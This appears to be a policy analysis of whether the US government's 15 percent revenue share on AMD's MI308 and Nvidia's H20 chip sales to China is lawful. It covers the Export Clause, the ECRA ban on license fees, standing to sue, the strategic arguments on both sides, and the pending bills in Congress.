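AMD's 15 percent payment on the MI308 would come to tens of millions of dollars, a tiny sum for the US government, but lawyers, former security officials and members of both parties have objected to the arrangement. Much of the argument mixes up two issues: whether American companies should sell chips like the MI308 to China, and whether the government may take a share of the revenue for allowing it. Someone who thinks the chip is harmless could still consider the payment illegal. The Progressive Policy Institute, a think tank close to centrist Democrats, took no position on the effects of the sales but argued that officials should use "objective national security criteria" to decide whether to allow them.

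### The Export Clause

The Constitution bars the federal government from putting any "Tax or Duty" on "Articles exported from any State". Some delegates to the Constitutional Convention of 1787, including Alexander Hamilton, wanted the federal government to be able to tax exports, according to Fortune (2025), but they lost to the states that depended on crop exports. The clause binds Congress as well as the president, so a new statute could not legalize an export tax that the clause forbids.

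The Supreme Court has read the clause broadly. *United States v. IBM* (1996) concerned a 4 percent federal tax on premiums paid to foreign insurers, which IBM had paid when it insured goods it was shipping abroad. The government argued that the clause should permit a tax that treats exports no worse than anything else. The Court rejected this and kept to an older ruling that a tax on insuring an export shipment amounts to a tax on the export. The Congressional Research Service notes that the Court does allow general taxes that also reach exporters, such as a tax on a company's entire net income. AMD's payment looks more like the insurance tax because it applies only to sales to China.

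The government may also charge exporters for services it provides, but under *United States v. U.S. Shoe* (1998), the charge must reflect how much they use those services. Shippers in that case had to pay 0.125 percent of the value of their cargo toward the upkeep of harbors. The Court unanimously struck the charge down for exports because the value of a cargo is a poor measure of how much the ship uses the harbor. The 15 percent payment has the same defect because it rises with the value of the order, while BIS has much the same application to review. At the reported price of $12,000 per chip, AMD would owe $180,000 on an order of 100 MI308s and $18 million on 10,000.

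The constitutional case is weakest on whether the chips are exported from the United States at all. Vivian Dong, a former law-firm litigator and now programs director at Legal Advocates for Safe Science & Technology, argues in *Trump's Illegal AI Chip Export Controls, and Who Can Challenge Them* (2026) that the payments are illegal. But she concedes that Nvidia's H20 ships from Taiwan, and that some cases apply the Export Clause only to goods leaving US soil. The Supreme Court has not settled the point. If AMD also ships the MI308 directly from Taiwan to China, which seems likely, a court could find that the chip was not exported "from any State".

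### The ban on license fees

The Export Control Reform Act (ECRA) applies regardless of the chip's route, because it covers foreign-made goods under US jurisdiction as well as goods that leave the United States. Under the U.S. Code (2023), "No fee may be charged in connection with the submission, processing, or consideration" of a license application. The ban includes applications under any regulation based on ECRA, which would include the provision BIS probably used for the MI308.

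The government's best textual defense is that the ban mentions submitting, processing and considering an application, but not granting a license. The government could argue that it reviews applications for free and collects only on later sales. This reads "in connection with" narrowly and fits badly with what happened. According to the Tax Policy Center, Trump recalled telling Nvidia's Jensen Huang, "I want 20 percent if I'm going to approve this for you", which makes the payment a condition of approval. According to the Congressional Research Service, no court seems to have interpreted the ban.

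Dong adds a third objection, that only Congress can levy taxes and it has passed no law authorizing this one. This objection does not depend on the chip's route or the meaning of "fee". In February 2026 the Supreme Court held that a statute on economic emergencies did not let the president impose tariffs. Having found no taxing power in that broad statute, the Court is unlikely to find one in ECRA, which forbids even application fees.

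### Three possible defenses

The administration does not appear to have published a legal justification for the 15 percent share, so most defenses of it have come from commentators.

The payment would be truly voluntary if AMD could refuse it and still receive its licenses, but Trump's account suggests that it could not. Nvidia and AMD did agree to pay. But companies also choose whether to apply for an export license, and ECRA still bans application fees. Similarly, IBM chose to buy foreign insurance, and the Supreme Court still struck down the tax on its premiums.

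Calling the payment a contract term may not keep courts from treating it as a tax, because they look at how a charge works in practice rather than at its name. The government can charge for things it owns, such as the oil under federal land, but an export license lifts a restriction that the government itself imposed. Derek Scissors of the conservative American Enterprise Institute said in Fortune's *We negotiated a little deal* (2025) that officials might call the payment a fee, but that a percentage of sales revenue is a standard tax. Maginative's *NVIDIA and AMD to Give U.S. 15% of China AI‑Chip Revenue* suggested that the administration might defend the payment as a user fee. That defense would invite the *U.S. Shoe* objection and concede that the payment is a fee, which ECRA forbids.

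The most serious of the three defenses is that a tariff on imports avoids the problem, because Section 232 of the Trade Expansion Act does authorize duties on imports that threaten national security. This defense applies to the 25 percent tariff of January 2026 on faster chips such as AMD's MI325X, and probably not to the MI308. The government can argue that the tariff is a real import measure because chips made in the United States would be exempt and some imports for domestic use might be subject to it.

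But the tariff exempts most domestic uses, and without BIS's testing rule the chips would not enter the United States. The Congressional Research Service suggests a court might see this as "adjusting imports to impose tariffs", the reverse of what the law allows. In a Senate Finance Committee (2026) letter, Ron Wyden and Richard Neal, the senior Democrats on the two congressional tax committees, said the system appears to be an unconstitutional export tax.

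The tariff therefore fixes one legal weakness of the 15 percent share and creates another:

| Objection | 15 percent share (MI308, H20) | 25 percent tariff (MI325X, H200) |
|---|---|---|
| Export Clause | Weaker if the chips go straight from Taiwan to China | Stronger, because the chips leave from the United States |
| ECRA fee ban | Applies on its natural reading | Depends on whether a customs duty is "in connection with" a license |
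| No authority from Congress | Strong | Weaker, because Section 232 allows duties |

Gregory Meeks, the senior Democrat on the House Foreign Affairs Committee, said that Nvidia's general counsel, Tim Teter, considered the government's share of H20 sales illegal (EconoTimes, *Meeks Says Nvidia Counsel Considered U.S. Government's H20 Sales Share Illegal*, 2026). "They were trying to do something illegal," Meeks said (Shilov, *Congressman accuses Nvidia, Trump of violating constitutional restrictions on GPU export fees*, 2026). This is an opponent's account of Teter's view, but if accurate, it would help explain why the government moved from a private arrangement to a tariff.

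### Who could sue

A plaintiff in federal court needs standing, which means a concrete injury that the challenged action caused and that a ruling could repair. AMD and Nvidia have the clearest injury because they owe the money, but they also have the least reason to sue. If a court struck down the payment, the government could refuse them licenses, and they would lose the 85 percent of the revenue that they keep under the arrangement.

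Dong lists many other possible plaintiffs, including Chinese chipmakers that face new competition, American cloud companies that rent computing power to Chinese customers, and US buyers whose own orders might take longer. She argues that the licenses would not exist without the payments, so anyone the licenses hurt can challenge the payments. But a win in court might not help a rival chipmaker, because the government could respond by issuing the same licenses for free.

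Chinese customers and US states have a more direct claim because the payment could cost them money. A Chinese buyer might have paid a higher price, but it is unlikely to risk its supply by suing. A state such as California could argue that the payment reduces AMD's taxable income, but the loss would be small. At the state's corporate tax rate of 8.84 percent, a $58.5 million payment would cost California about $5 million if all of AMD's sales were attributed to the state, and only a fraction are.

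ECRA also shields BIS from most ordinary challenges to agency decisions. Dong thinks courts could still hear a constitutional claim or a claim that BIS had violated an explicit prohibition in the statute.

No one appears to have asked a court to strike down the payments. The closest case is a suit that two Nvidia shareholders filed in Delaware in January 2026 (Montgomery, 2026, *Nvidia Sued In Del. For US 'Tax' On Chip Deal With China*). They alleged unlawful agreements with the government but asked only for company records. In March, an Intel investor sued over a different deal, the government's purchase of a 10 percent stake in Intel. The investor is seeking money and named the Commerce Department as a defendant, according to Bloomberg Government's *Howard Lutnick, Intel CEO Sued Over Firm's Sale of 10% to US* (2026). AMD's shareholders could bring a similar suit, but they would have to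 explain how AMD's directors harmed the company by accepting a deal that let it sell inventory it had already written off.

### The case for the deal

Trump argued that the chips were old and that the country should get something for allowing their export. He called the H20 "obsolete" and said he had wanted the money for the country, not for himself. In August 2025, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent described the arrangement as a beta test that the government might extend to other industries.

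One Wall Street firm estimated that the deal would raise about $2 billion, according to the Tax Policy Center. A 15 percent share of AMD's reported and forecast MI308 sales through early 2026 and Nvidia's $50 million of H20 sales in its October 2025 quarter would come to only about $80 million.

The strategic argument for allowing sales is stronger. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said in July 2025 that the United States should sell China enough for its developers to become "addicted to the American technology stack". Developers who write software for American chips have a reason to keep buying them, and sales by AMD or Nvidia take revenue from Huawei, China's leading AI chipmaker. David Sacks, then Trump's AI adviser, warned that a complete ban would give Huawei the whole Chinese market and the income to compete abroad. Nvidia compared the situation to 5G, the mobile network technology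 in which Huawei took the lead. It told the Associated Press that America's AI technology "can be the world's standard if we race".

AMD has said less in public. When licenses became a prospect again in July 2025, it praised the administration's progress in the trade talks and its commitment to American leadership in AI. That May, Lisa Su had told a Senate committee that export controls should balance security against wide adoption of American technology, because other suppliers would fill any gap and improve as people used their products. AMD has not publicly defended the payment itself. In saying that AMD was prepared to pay, Su treated it as a condition of doing business.

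The argument about developers is weaker for AMD than for Nvidia because much of the lock-in comes from Nvidia's CUDA. A Chinese company that moves its programs from CUDA to AMD's ROCm also gets practice in switching suppliers.

### The case against

Critics reply that a payment does not reduce a security risk. An MI308 can do the same work in China whether or not AMD pays the US government $1,800. Liza Tobin, who worked on China at the National Security Council under Trump and Joe Biden, asked whether Lockheed Martin would next sell F-35s to China for a 15 percent commission. Raja Krishnamoorthi, then the senior Democrat on the House committee on China, said, "We shouldn't be gambling with our national security to raise revenue."

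This objection is strong when the payment is the reason for approval, but it does not rule out the sale itself. Export controls always involve weighing drawbacks against benefits, and an official could reasonably conclude that the MI308's risk is small enough to accept for a commercial or diplomatic gain. But that official should then be willing to approve the chip without the payment.

Another concern is that the revenue share gives the government a financial reason to approve licenses. John Moolenaar, the Republican chairman of the same House committee, warned against a precedent that would encourage it to license technology that strengthens China's AI. The sums from the MI308 are too small to create much of an incentive, but those from faster chips could be large enough. *Trump initially demanded 50% of Nvidia's China chip sales, CEO says* (Cameron, 2026) reports that Huang told lawmakers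 in December 2026 that the Chinese market Nvidia had left was worth about $100 billion a year, a quarter of which would be $25 billion.

Events since August 2025 support the critics' prediction that the deal would spread. Cameron reports that Trump first asked for 50 percent for the H200, Huang proposed 15, and they settled on 25. Huang also said that Nvidia would "of course comply" if the government wanted the same 25 percent on its newer Blackwell chips. Foreign governments may conclude that US export controls are negotiable. The Congressional Research Service notes that, according to some former officials, the United States used to refuse when China tried to negotiate over them. Now that Washington has traded controls for revenue and rare earths, it will find it harder to refuse Beijing.

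Some people who generally favor freer trade have also opposed the arrangement. The libertarian Cato Institute saw "several serious problems" with it, including its legality.

### How much the chips help China

The MI308 and H20 are better suited to generating text than to training models. Twenty former officials and policy experts, including the former deputy national security adviser Matt Pottinger, stressed this in a July 2025 letter asking Lutnick to keep the H20 out of China. The distinction between training and use has also become less clear, because in reinforcement learning, developers train a model on the results of its attempts at many problems, and much of the computing goes into generating those attempts.

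Huawei could already supply some of what the MI308 offers. Its main AI chip of 2025, the Ascend 910C, reportedly does about 780 trillion 16-bit operations per second, more than two and a half times the MI308's maximum. It has less memory, with 128 gigabytes to the MI308's 192, but Huawei was limited more by how many chips it could make. Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, told Congress in June 2025 that Huawei would make at most 200,000 Ascend chips that year.

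AMD's reported and forecast sales imply roughly 41,000 MI308s. Compared with Huawei's output on Kessler's estimate, if every chip were a 910C, they look like this:

| | 41,000 MI308s | 200,000 Ascend 910Cs | MI308s as a share of Huawei's |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16-bit operations per second | under 12.3 quintillion | 156 quintillion | under 8% |
| Memory | 7.9 million GB | 25.6 million GB | 31% |

The MI308s would have added little computing power but a lot of memory. The memory matters because China could make very little high-bandwidth memory in 2025, and the United States had restricted its sale as a separate product. The calculation is rough, and some private estimates of Huawei's output were much higher than Kessler's. Using those estimates would shrink both percentages.

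Chinese developers also found Huawei's chips harder to train on. The Financial Times reported in August 2025 that DeepSeek had tried to train a new model on Huawei's Ascend chips, run into persistent failures and gone back to Nvidia for training, while still using Ascend to run the model. Huawei was therefore closest to replacing American chips for running models, the work for which the MI308 is best suited. This weakens the security case against the MI308 in particular, but it also means AMD was selling in the part of the market where customers could most easily switch to Huawei.

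There is little sign that the sales slowed China's own chip effort. In September 2025, a month after the revenue deal, Huawei announced three more generations of Ascend chips and said it would use its own high-bandwidth memory. *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (James, 2026) reports that by August 2026 only a limited number of H200s had reached China and Chinese chips dominated the market. Most of the H200s each buyer was allowed had to stay outside the mainland.

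Beijing discouraged purchases and American companies sold few chips, so the outcome is not a fair test of Lutnick's theory. It still shows a flaw in the theory, because developers cannot become dependent on chips that their government does not want them to buy. Huawei's progress does not prove that the controls backfired, since Beijing had been promoting domestic chips for years before the MI308 needed a license.

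The buyers' identities add to the critics' case. Alibaba, which reportedly planned a large MI308 order, is on the Pentagon's 2026 list of alleged Chinese military companies, as Inquisitr's *House panel details 879,868 approved Nvidia and AMD chips for China* (2026) noted. The listing makes the possibility of military use harder to dismiss, though it does not prove that Alibaba would use AMD's chips that way.

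### Bills in Congress

Several bills would restrict or condition chip sales to China, but Congress has concentrated on the sales and largely left the payments alone:

- **GAIN AI Act:** This would have made chipmakers offer their products to US customers before selling them to China. The Senate included it in its defense bill in October 2025, but negotiators dropped it from the final version that December.
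- **SAFE Chips Act:** A bipartisan group of senators introduced this bill in December 2025. For 30 months it would have blocked licenses for chips faster than those China could already get. It had not passed when BIS opened the way for the H200 and MI325X a month later.
- **H.R. 6875:** This House bill would generally prohibit licenses for certain chips unless Congress approved them by joint resolution, according to the Congressional Research Service.

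The AI OVERWATCH Act, which would give Congress a say over such licenses, became part of the fiscal 2027 defense bill in July 2026. At the end of September, Nvidia and AMD were lobbying the administration to remove or soften the provisions, according to *China Chip Export Controls Targeted by Nvidia and AMD* (Mills, 2026). The MI308 falls below the main limits on the control list, so whether a final version would apply to it depends on how that version defines a covered chip.

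Particle.news' *Trump Ties Nvidia and AMD's China AI Chip Licenses to 15% Revenue* reported in 2025 that House members were drafting a bill to require congressional approval of similar revenue-sharing deals. No such bill seems to have advanced. Any bill that hasn't passed when this Congress ends on January 3, 2027 will lapse. Meeks has said that more hearings on Nvidia's chip sales will follow that month.
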